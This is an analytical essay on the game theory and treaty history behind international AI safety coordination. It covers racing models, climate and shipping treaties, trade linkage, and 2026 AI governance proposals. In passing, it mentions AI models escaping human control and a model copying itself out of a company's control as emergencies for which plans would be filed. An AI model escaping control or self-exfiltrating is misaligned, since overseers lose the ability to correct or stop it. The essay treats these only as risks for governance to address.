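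*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) states that there is no consensus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 per cent or more.

Ten per cent is far above 1 per cent, but it is an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole, and the choice depends on how much risk racing adds. If careful development carried a 9.5 per cent risk and a race carried 10, the difference would be 0.5 percentage points, and the states would again face a prisoner's dilemma. A government could therefore be very worried about AI and still think that slowing down would achieve little.

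### When the finish is close or one side is ahead

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) combines both games in one model of countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Getting AGI first is worth *A*, and getting it second is worth *B*. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates.

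A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared harm from the danger. If first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and *x* is 30 per cent, accelerating gains 16. Both countries then accelerate if the shared harm is 10, but if it is 20, caution is stable once both have chosen it.

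Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. In the example with a danger of 10, suppose caution earns 1 more than acceleration in each of those rounds. If both countries commit to one strategy until AGI arrives, caution is stable only when the chance of it arriving in any given round is below about 14 per cent. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, because there are fewer ordinary gains left to protect. An agreement that looked safe when AGI seemed decades away could therefore fail once it seemed two years away.

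Both countries in this model are equally capable and agree about the risk. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the two sides agree about the risk, but they allow one to be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The table, based on their formulas, shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning, before a state pauses. It covers a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

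| Position | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always | Above 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | Above 3.6 | Above 16.4 |

At a multiple of 5, two equal rivals might both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. A clear leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then pause too. At a multiple of 2, the leader would still pause but the laggard would race, hoping to overtake.

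This is more hopeful than Aarne and Petrie's model, in which a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would join an agreement only if it thought a catastrophe fairly likely. The difference arises because Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as making development safe without ending the contest. Somebody still builds superintelligence, usually the leader. The leader would find it much harder to accept a limit that permanently took away its prize.

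### Catastrophes with a known threshold

Climate treaties face a similar problem. Cutting emissions is normally a prisoner's dilemma, because each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) examines what would change if emissions above a certain level set off a catastrophe.

In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries can avoid the catastrophe only by cutting emissions by 600 units in total, or 30 units each, at a cost of 450 per country. Leaving the catastrophe aside, a country that cut only 1 unit would be 420.5 better off, even after the extra gradual warming. But the total would then fall short, and the catastrophe would follow.

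Any country that would lose more than 420.5 in the catastrophe therefore makes its full cut if the others make theirs. The known threshold turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces" the agreement, so the treaty needs no penalties and only has to assign each country its share.

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference, since countries can act on the average, but not knowing where the threshold lies can ruin the agreement. If a catastrophe would cost each of the same 20 countries 1,000, and the threshold could be anywhere between 500 and 700, each country has to cut 35 units to be safe.

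A country that cuts 6 instead of 35 gains 565.5 before counting the added risk of catastrophe. That risk rises by only 14.5 percentage points, an expected loss of 145, so the country cuts 6. The others have the same incentive, so the total falls far below 500 and catastrophe becomes certain, although every country would have been much better off if all had cut 35.

A little uncertainty would not stop countries from complying in this example. If the threshold lay between 595 and 605, one country's shirking would still make the catastrophe certain, so all countries would comply. But Barrett found that opportunities for this kind of coordination are extremely limited.

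### Do people behave this way?

Barrett compared the theory with an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six students received €40 each and played ten rounds without talking to one another. In each round, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

Each player went home with €20 if all six paid €2 a round, and could expect €4 if nobody paid. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, even though they knew exactly what the target was. Barrett attributed the failures mainly to the ban on communication and showed that a treaty among the players could have held.

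Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg then tested a version of the threshold model in the laboratory. Their *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reported that groups could generally avoid a catastrophe when they knew the threshold, even if they did not know how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

Nobody knows how much computing power would produce a model that people could not control, or whether any single quantity marks the danger. Governments could agree on a limit, such as the 10²⁴ calculations in Trager and colleagues' licensing proposal, but a developer that exceeded it by 1 per cent would expect no harm, probably correctly. Climate negotiators have the same difficulty. They agreed to limit warming to 2°C, but one estimate that Barrett cites puts the critical concentration of carbon dioxide anywhere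 between 350 and 550 parts per million.

Without a visible threshold, the danger can build up in small steps. Suppose each new model gains its developer 10 and adds 0.2 per cent to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost the developer 1,000. The expected loss is 2, so the developer builds the model, and its rival does the same. After each has built ten models, their gains over each other have cancelled out and the added risk is about 4 per cent.

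The experiments are only a rough guide to how governments would behave. The students risked tens of euros and had equal resources, and none of them gained power over the others by paying less. In Barrett's model, climate catastrophe depends on total emissions, whereas one reckless AI developer might cause a disaster alone. A known threshold would then give each developer a strong reason not to cross it, but a single developer that did not believe in the threshold could still cause a disaster despite everyone else's restraint.

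Better science could therefore reduce the need for enforcement. If researchers could show that models with a particular, measurable ability reliably escaped human control, a rule against building them would be more like Barrett's treaty with a known threshold. The evidence would have to convince even the most sceptical party able to build such a model.

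## What happened when treaties tied costly duties to shared benefits?

When restraint alone doesn't benefit countries, governments can use linkage, which means tying the duty to something countries want anyway. Negotiators can either write the duty into a technical standard that others have to match, as when ports admit only tankers with certain pollution controls, or withhold a benefit, usually trade, from countries that refuse it.

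Both forms rely on exclusion, but a technical standard is easier to apply than a trade ban. A port inspector only has to judge a ship, whereas a government imposing a ban has to judge another government and may cause a dispute with it.

### Appeals, punishment and coordination

Barrett's *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016) compares three kinds of environmental treaty. Many appeal to countries to act in the common interest. Some call on members to punish free riders, countries that benefit from others' efforts without contributing. A few coordinate countries' actions. Barrett's 2016 slides on *The Paris Agreement* describe the international system as "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination".

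A simple model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) helps explain why. Suppose ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 3, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. If *z* countries make the cut, each of them gets *z* − 3 and each of the others gets *z*. Each country would get 7 if all ten cut. But a country's own cut leaves it 2 worse off whatever the others do, so an appeal to the common interest will not persuade a selfish government to cut.

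The other nine could threaten to stop their own cuts if one country stopped. But once it had stopped, they would still get 6 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would rather let it free ride. The threat is believable only for groups of four or fewer. If one of four countries leaves, the other three each pay 3 to get 3, so they lose nothing by stopping too. But four countries gain only 1 each from cooperating.

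For 200 countries to keep cooperating in this way, a cut would have to cost each of them at least 199, again leaving a gain of only 1. Barrett concluded that this kind of threat can sustain worldwide cooperation only when countries have little to gain from cooperating.

Linking pollution cuts to trade adds a different threat. Suppose each pair of the ten countries also trades, and this trade is worth 1 to each partner. If the countries that cut pollution refuse to trade with those that don't, the rest can trade only among themselves.

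| Other countries that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 16 | 9 |

A country now does better by cutting if at least six others cut. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with two stable outcomes, a good one in which all ten countries cut and a bad one in which none do. A country that stopped cutting while the other nine continued would lower its payoff from 16 to 9, and one that started cutting alone would lower its payoff from 9 to −2.

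Even that depends on how much trade is at stake. If trade with each partner were worth only 0.2, a country that left the full group would lose 1.8 and save 2, so it would leave.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, was more optimistic. Without penalties on outsiders, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable, but small trade penalties could hold a large coalition together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that this result assumes outsiders have agreed in advance not to retaliate. That promise is hard to believe, because a country that faces a new tariff usually gains by imposing one of its own. If outsiders can retaliate, linkage produces at best a game like the one in the table.

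### Tankers that ports could turn away

After delivering their oil, tankers used to fill some of their cargo tanks with sea water as ballast and rinse out others. Crews then emptied the oily water into the sea before reaching the next port. Only about 0.4 per cent of a cargo stuck to the tanks, but Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimated that this amounted to 400 tons on an average voyage and at least a million tons a year for the world's fleet.

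MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limited the oil a captain could discharge: no visible oil within 50 miles of a coast, no more than 60 litres per mile elsewhere, and no more than one part in 15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity on any one voyage. It also required large tankers built after 1982 to have separate ballast tanks and a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Older large tankers needed one or the other.

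Separate ballast tanks cost shipowners an extra $5 million per tanker and $1,500 per voyage, and brought them no economic benefit, but careful handling of the oil could save $17,000 a voyage. Most countries with large fleets therefore preferred the discharge limits and objected to the equipment rules.

In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell found much higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, even though the equipment rules were more expensive to follow. A captain could break a discharge limit far from land, where surveillance aircraft might never see it. For the 60-litre limit, only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute, and countries with strong shipping interests had little desire to do so. But an inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had separate ballast tanks, and the port could detain the tanker if it didn't.

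Coastal countries were willing to hold ships because they suffered from the oil on their beaches, and holding one ship did them little harm if another could bring the next cargo. They also had a clear legal right to do so, since a ship that voluntarily enters a country's port comes under its jurisdiction, as a National Academies report explains.

Suppose the equipment costs a tanker owner $5 million, and access to each country's ports is worth $1 million over the ship's life. Once six countries turn away tankers without the equipment, the owner will install it, even if its own government does not care about pollution. Each additional country that adopts the rule gives the remaining owners more reason to install the equipment.

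American power is the main rival explanation. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain to the United States, which wanted much stricter rules and had far more power to get them. Shipping countries accepted the equipment rules largely to avoid an even costlier American proposal for double hulls.

This explains much of why governments adopted the rules, but not why shipowners obeyed one and broke the other. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave owners a strong incentive to cheat. American pressure and easy inspection probably both mattered, at different stages.

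By 2014, 152 countries with 99.2 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage had joined MARPOL, according to Maritime Reporter (2014). But inspectors can check whether a ship has a tank more easily than whether the ship has deteriorated. The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker, broke up off France in 1999 with more than 31,000 tons of heavy fuel oil aboard. *Revisiting the Thames Formula* (2009) notes that the ship was badly deteriorated, although it was registered in Malta and classed by an Italian society that certifies ships.

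### The Montreal Protocol and its trade ban

In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The treaty limited both production and consumption, and it defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore couldn't meet its targets by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals instead.

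Members also had to stop trading these chemicals, and products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point after which the shrinking market all but forced the remaining countries to join.

According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, members never had to impose the ban. The threat was enough because members would have gained by carrying it out. If a member had closed its CFC factories while an outsider opened new ones and exported the output, the member would have lost business without protecting the ozone layer. Refusing the imports would have prevented this.

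By 2009, 196 governments had ratified the treaty. It also slowed climate change, because many of the banned chemicals trap heat. Barrett cites an estimate that it had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was meant to.

Countries had reasons to join besides the trade ban. From 1990, rich countries paid into a fund that covered developing countries' costs of complying. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, while a thinner ozone layer would have caused many deaths from skin cancer. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost. *Earth stewardship* (2022) credits the trade threat with only part of the treaty's success.

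The best evidence that the trade ban worked is a study by Ulrich Wagner, cited by Barrett and Dannenberg, which found that early members caused other countries to join because of the ban. The fund alone would not explain that pattern, since a country's compensation didn't depend on how many others had joined. Falling prices for substitutes might explain some of it. It seems most likely that many countries already stood to gain from the treaty and that the ban put those outside it at a disadvantage.

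The treaty's negotiators had also intended to ban trade in products made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them. Experts judged this impracticable because inspectors couldn't readily tell whether a product had been made with CFCs. Customs officers similarly couldn't tell whether an engineer had designed a car's brakes with uncertified AI.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

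The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) applies pressure through public lists. The G7 group of rich democracies set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and in 1990 it published forty recommendations for governments, such as requiring banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations are not a treaty, and no court can make a country follow them.

In June 2000 the task force named 15 countries and territories it considered uncooperative, including the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama and Russia. It added eight more in 2001. By October 2006 it had taken all 23 off the list, after they made reforms. It later adopted a "grey list" for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses and a "black list" for the most serious cases.

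The lists work mainly through banks. Suppose a London bank handles payments for a small country. Once the country is listed, the extra checks and the risk of a fine cost the bank more than it earns from the business, so it drops the business. The bank doesn't need to care about money laundering to do this, because it is protecting itself, much like an online shop that blocks anonymous agents. The listed country loses far more than the bank does, and some of the harm falls on ordinary people who want to send money abroad.

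It is hard to say how much of the reform the lists caused. Small financial centres were under direct pressure from the United States and European governments at the same time, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments more interested in terrorist financing. Some countries probably also wanted cleaner banks for their own sake. But a public list has an advantage over a private complaint from Washington because every bank in the world can read the list.

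The pressure is much weaker on a country that has little banking business left to lose. North Korea and Iran have spent years on the black list, but both were already under heavy sanctions. The pressure is also awkward to use against powerful countries. The task force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on the black list.

A government can also pass the required law and then rarely use it. In 2013, the task force began grading how well countries' measures worked, as well as whether they had the right laws. This test is better but harder to apply, because a country with few money-laundering convictions may have little crime or prosecutors who rarely pursue it.

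### An experiment with linked payoffs

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of linkage in real treaties. They cannot, for example, observe how the Montreal Protocol would have worked without its trade ban. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore tested linkage in an experiment with 600 students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for 25 rounds and earned €0.04 per point.

Each round, every student chose whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing gave 2 points to each of the five players, while not contributing gave 5 points to that student alone. The game also had a stand-in for trade, worth either 3 points or 1 point per partner. Everybody traded with everybody unless trade was linked to contributing, in which case contributors traded only with contributors and the others only with one another. The students saw none of these labels, just red and black cards and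 tables of payoffs.

The payoffs for the version with valuable trade were as follows.

| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not linked: contribute** | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| **Not linked: don't contribute** | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| **Linked: contribute** | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| **Linked: don't contribute** | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without linkage, a student always gained 3 points by not contributing. Linkage made contributing the better choice if at least three others also contributed. But a student who expected only two others to contribute would get 12 points by contributing and 15 by not contributing, so a cautious student had reason not to. When trade was worth only 1 point per partner, contributing was better only if all four others contributed.

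A half-successful attempt at linkage was worse than no linkage. If two of the five players contributed in the linked game, each contributor got 7 and each of the others got 15. Without linkage, the same choices would have given them 16 and 21.

Every group played five rounds without linkage, then four more sets of five rounds, voting before each set on whether to link. Under one rule, a single vote imposed linkage on the whole group, and everyone could still choose whether to contribute. Under the other, linkage needed three of five votes, or four when trade was worth less, and those who voted for it had to contribute. Each row in the table below covers 20 groups.

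| Rule and value of trade | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, high | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Majority and commitment, high | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| One vote, low | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Majority and commitment, low | 40% | 75% | 100% |

In the opening rounds, before anyone could link, students contributed 40 to 46 per cent of the time, so linkage could more than double contributions. But it was unreliable when one player could impose it. When trade was valuable, four of the 19 groups that tried linkage failed to coordinate. When trade was less valuable, linkage failed about half the time, and linked groups never earned significantly more than unlinked ones. After 15 of the 18 failures, groups kept failing or gave up on linkage.

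The commitment made the difference. Barrett and Dannenberg also tried a majority vote that left everyone free afterwards, and it did no better than the single vote. Under the rule with commitment, a student could not lose by voting for linkage, at least in theory, because linkage took effect only if there were enough contributors. Many still voted against it at first. In a questionnaire afterwards, students who had never played the linked game expected others to behave much the same with or without linkage.

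The players were students with equal weight and little at stake, as in the experiments with catastrophe thresholds, so none resembled a country whose market the others needed. The experiment is better evidence about how easily people miss a good outcome than about how often a real treaty would fail.

### When linkage works and how it fails

A threat has to be credible to work. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel in breach of world trade rules. The European Union responded by preparing tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state. The threat was credible because Europeans could buy oranges elsewhere. President Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003.

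The Kyoto Protocol's penalties were much less convincing. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a more generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part. Other members could suspend its right to trade emission permits, but suspending a large seller would raise the price for every country that needed permits, so those countries had reason to oppose it. Barrett reported that in 2005 Canada's emissions were 30 per cent above its target, and that its government had given up on meeting the target.

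Outsiders may also form their own bloc. Suppose the ten countries in the earlier example belong to two regions of five. Trade with a partner in the same region is worth 1.5, and trade with one in the other region is worth 0.2. If only the first region cuts pollution, each of its members gets 8 and would get 5 by leaving. Each country in the second region gets 11 and would get 4 by joining. The threat of losing trade keeps the first region's members in the agreement but puts little pressure on the second region, whose most valuable trade is internal. No country gains by switching alone, though each of the ten would get 14 if both regions cut.

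Shipping may be moving in this direction. The Atlantic Council's *The deterioration of the global maritime order* (2025) says that several large countries are undermining the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that oversees MARPOL, and that the United States has left its talks on greenhouse gases. The paper proposes that willing countries form a "maritime 'elite league'" with stricter rules. The league could protect its members' coasts, but ships its ports turned away could still operate elsewhere.

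Penalties can also weaken the duty they were meant to enforce. Barrett warned that governments may water down an agreement so that they never risk a real punishment. That would produce the kind of shallow treaty that Downs and colleagues described, so negotiators who add a trade sanction need to agree on the duty at the same time.

Failed linkage can also damage the cooperation it relied on. Countries that had traded freely for decades might impose tariffs on each other over a pollution treaty and end up with neither free trade nor clean air. Barrett and Dannenberg avoided calling the failures in their experiment trade wars because they had assumed that trade would continue without linkage, but they thought a trade war was a clear possibility.

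One precaution is to let a linked agreement take effect only after enough countries have joined, so that no country has to start excluding others while the coalition is too small to benefit its members. MARPOL and the Montreal Protocol both had such a minimum. The drawback is delay. Governments signed MARPOL in 1973, but it took effect only in 1983, after they merged it with a revised version.

A later treaty on ballast water, which can carry invasive species between oceans, took even longer to come into force. Governments adopted it in 2004, and it took effect in September 2017, after countries with more than 35 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage had joined. Treatment equipment could cost $1 million per ship, and a system the IMO had approved might still fail separate American standards. Shipowners had good reason to wait until they knew which equipment the ports would accept.

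## Which safety duties could the AI tasks carry, and how much?

Ports could believably threaten to turn away a badly equipped tanker because they could wait for the next one. Four of the AI tasks also involve a benefit that can be withheld. Developers want governments to accept their test results, other companies to share lessons from incidents, and websites to admit their agents. They also need chips. Each benefit suits a particular duty because whoever controls the benefit can check at the same time whether the developer has met the duty. For example, a government that reads a test result can ask who ran the test.

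The first three columns of the table describe possible arrangements, none of which fully exists yet. The last two are judgements based on the evidence so far, and nobody has measured them.

| Benefit | Duty | Who would exclude whom | Likely point of exit (judgement) | How much duty it could carry (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many governments accept one test result | Independent testing | Governments would refuse results from developers that tested themselves | The test holds up a valuable release | Moderate: an outside evaluator and a short delay |
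| Members see each other's incident reports | Reporting near misses | Members would withhold details from developers that file nothing | The first embarrassing near miss | Light |
| Websites and payment companies admit an AI agent | A named operator answers for what the agent does | Shops and banks would block agents without a named operator | Claims for damage exceed the extra sales | Light, or moderate where fraud is common |
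| Supply of advanced chips | Security, and proof of how the chips are used | Supplier governments would refuse licences | Other chips become good enough | Heavy for buyers with no alternative, light for China |

### One test instead of ten

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the lack of mutual recognition across borders as one of the obstacles to common rules. Suppose ten governments each require their own test before a developer can sell a model, and each test costs $3 million. The developer would pay $30 million in total, but only $3 million if the governments accepted one another's results. The burden limit is therefore the $27 million that recognition would save.

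An independent evaluator with full access to the model might cost the developer $8 million. At $5 million a week, a two-week delay might cost another $10 million. The developer would accept both, but not a 13-week delay, which would cost $65 million.

Recognition saves money only because governments require tests. If only four of the ten did, it would save $9 million, enough to pay for the evaluator but not the delay. A government that wants to use recognition as a reward therefore needs a testing law first, and few governments yet require their own test before a release.

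Now suppose a rival network accepts any test a developer runs on itself, and eight of the ten governments also accept the rival's results. Outside the original arrangement, the developer would pay $3 million for one test that satisfied those eight and $6 million for the other two. The burden limit falls to $6 million, so the developer would no longer accept even the evaluator.

| What the ten governments do | Cost of testing outside | Cost inside, before duties | Burden limit |
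|---|---|---|---|
| All ten require a test | $30m | $3m | $27m |
| Only four require one | $12m | $3m | $9m |
| All ten require one, but eight also accept the rival's | $9m | $3m | $6m |
| Five of those eight stop accepting the rival's | $24m | $3m | $21m |

The rival provides $21 million of the $27 million saving without asking for anything in return, so the original members' leverage comes only from the remaining $6 million. They can recover most of their lost leverage by refusing the rival's results, as the last row shows. But each government that refuses has to run its own test or do without the model.

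These figures probably make the arrangement look better than it is. A week's delay may cost a leading developer far more than $5 million, while its tests would not cost much more than anyone else's. The value of having results accepted could plausibly cover the cost of independent testing, but is unlikely to cover the cost of a long wait.

A possible rival already exists, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, founded it in Shanghai in July 2026. A month earlier, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other bodies and agreements. It found no existing organisation that was open to any state,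 did not require shared values and put economic development first. It classed the network of AI safety institutes as a club for countries with shared values.

WAICO would weaken a testing arrangement only if its members began to recognise tests, or to supply models and chips, on easier terms. When Guey and colleagues wrote, WAICO had no budget or voting rules. But some countries have shown support for both WAICO and mandatory testing. Kazakhstan's president, for example, praised WAICO in July and signed a call for mandatory testing in September. Such countries could end up among the eight that accept either result.

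### Near misses, agents and chips

Members of an incident-sharing group could hardly withhold urgent warnings from anyone, but they could share detailed logs and analysis only with developers that report incidents. Suppose full access is worth 5 to a developer, and 3 of that comes from the urgent warnings. Members can withhold only the other 2, so a developer will not accept a reporting burden above 2.

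A developer can also escape the duty without leaving the group, by filing harmless reports and omitting embarrassing ones. User reports of the kind Singapore has proposed might expose some omissions, but not a near miss inside a laboratory. In October, governments asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster when AI systems carry out cyberattacks (Ng, 2026, *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster*). They would have had less reason to ask if companies already gained enough from disclosing incidents promptly.

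Adding the operator's name to each agent's requests would cost little, particularly as companies are already standardising how agents communicate with one another. Liability for damage the agents cause would be the larger cost. If an operator earns 100 when it identifies itself and every website admits its agents, and 90 when it stays anonymous, it will identify itself as long as it expects damage claims of no more than 10. If half its income came from websites that turned anonymous agents away, that limit would rise to 50. An operator might name a shell company with no money, so websites would also need to ask for insurance or a deposit.

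Access to advanced chips could come with the heaviest safety duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would keep access to these chips if they regulated and secured frontier AI development. The paper notes that some chips might be diverted, tension with China might grow, and big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions.

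Of the two duties in the chips row, security is easier to attach because a buyer already has some reason to protect its models. Verification is harder to accept because it requires the buyer to reveal how it uses its chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that chip makers would welcome auditable hardware because they could sell in more markets and follow one standard instead of several. This seems right only if governments open those markets in return. They withdrew the last such offer, the AI Diffusion Rule, before it took effect.

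*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that controls on chips are unlikely to last, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs. It suggests that democracies instead make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards. The leverage from market access would outlast a lead in chips, but these countries would have to be willing to do without a good foreign model that fails the standards.

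### What governments and others proposed in 2026

In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Evian, France. Hassabis asked for a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Two weeks later, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, but said that governments and civil society should help write the standards and that the standards should be enforceable, since a voluntary standard would be "only a suggestion, not a standard".

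The standards Brookings had in mind cover whether companies let other developers connect to their systems, share access to computing power, and submit to audits. Most of this is about competition, though a safety test could use the same mechanisms. Brookings's two models for enforcement were the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist and Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

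The blacklist model works because banks protect themselves by dropping risky customers. Brookings did not identify anyone who would do the same to an AI developer, though insurers and cloud providers might if dealing with a careless developer exposed them to losses. National regulators enforce Basel III, so a G7 government that followed that model would put the agreed standard into its own law. This route is more promising because it doesn't depend on finding a third party with the right incentives.

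On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland and ministers or leaders from 18 other countries, with the president of the European Commission, published a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They made three requests:

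- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

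The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies. In the text, the signatories did not promise to pass a law, offer companies a reward for complying, or threaten a penalty. Access to expertise would be valuable to a country without its own testing institute, but the signatories want everyone to have it, so they could hardly withhold it. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote. In a statement (2026) three days after the appeal, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed such calls but wanted practical solutions.

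Britain, France, Japan, six other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a longer text on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not among the signatories listed in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promised to set up ways to shut down their models, including during training.

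Developers also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A developer could satisfy that without changing its practices. The signatories saw value in sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover many near misses, but did not commit to sharing them. They wrote that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety but did not name any. A public repository cannot serve as an incentive, because companies that contribute nothing can read it too.

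Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a third plan on 30 November. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. UK AISI is due to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

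Burnham offered companies independent evaluation by UK AISI, and offered other countries the institute's expertise. This comes closer to an incentive than anything in the other two texts, because Britain could reserve the help for those who accept the compact, though so far it has not. A leading developer can find other evaluators, so the offer would not persuade OpenAI to delay a model. It would matter more to a small government, and might persuade one without a testing institute to share its incident reports.

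Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs support from the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which gives Britain a better starting point than the September signatories had. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could insist on a weaker text.

### Does modest cooperation lead to heavier duties?

All three texts propose fairly modest measures first. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, defended that approach in September, arguing that countries with different regulations can still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whose goal is far more demanding, recommends preparing by tracking chips and researching ways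 to verify how they are used.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because participants learn what to expect from one another from even partial cooperation. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for specified emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. Those with good plans could get public contracts, public computing power or lighter regulation. They might also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their plan required it.

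These rewards would give the registry some leverage, at least over companies that want government business. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they don't intend to carry out, and that the filings might give everyone false confidence.

An experiment supports starting small, under certain conditions. In *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), groups played 12 rounds. In each round, every person paid either a set stake or nothing, and everyone earned a return only if the whole group paid. Some groups faced a high stake throughout. Others had a low stake for six rounds and the high stake from round seven. In the rest, the stake rose a little each round until it reached the high level in round seven.

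| How the stake changed | Groups in which everyone paid in the last round |
|---|---|
| High from the start | 16.7% |
| Low, then a sudden jump | 33.3% |
| Gradual increase | 61.1% |

Players from the gradual version were also 12.2 percentage points more likely to pay when they joined a new group, though they became less willing after their new partners let them down.

This was an assurance game, in which nobody could profit from the others' contributions without contributing, and nobody could leave. A developer that releases a model while its rivals wait can both profit from their restraint and leave the arrangement. Ye and colleagues contrast their result with Andreoni and Samuelson's earlier experiment on a twice-played prisoner's dilemma. Starting small was still the best approach there, but cooperation was low in the round with the higher stake. Gradual steps can therefore build trust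 where it is lacking, but they do much less to counter a temptation to cheat.

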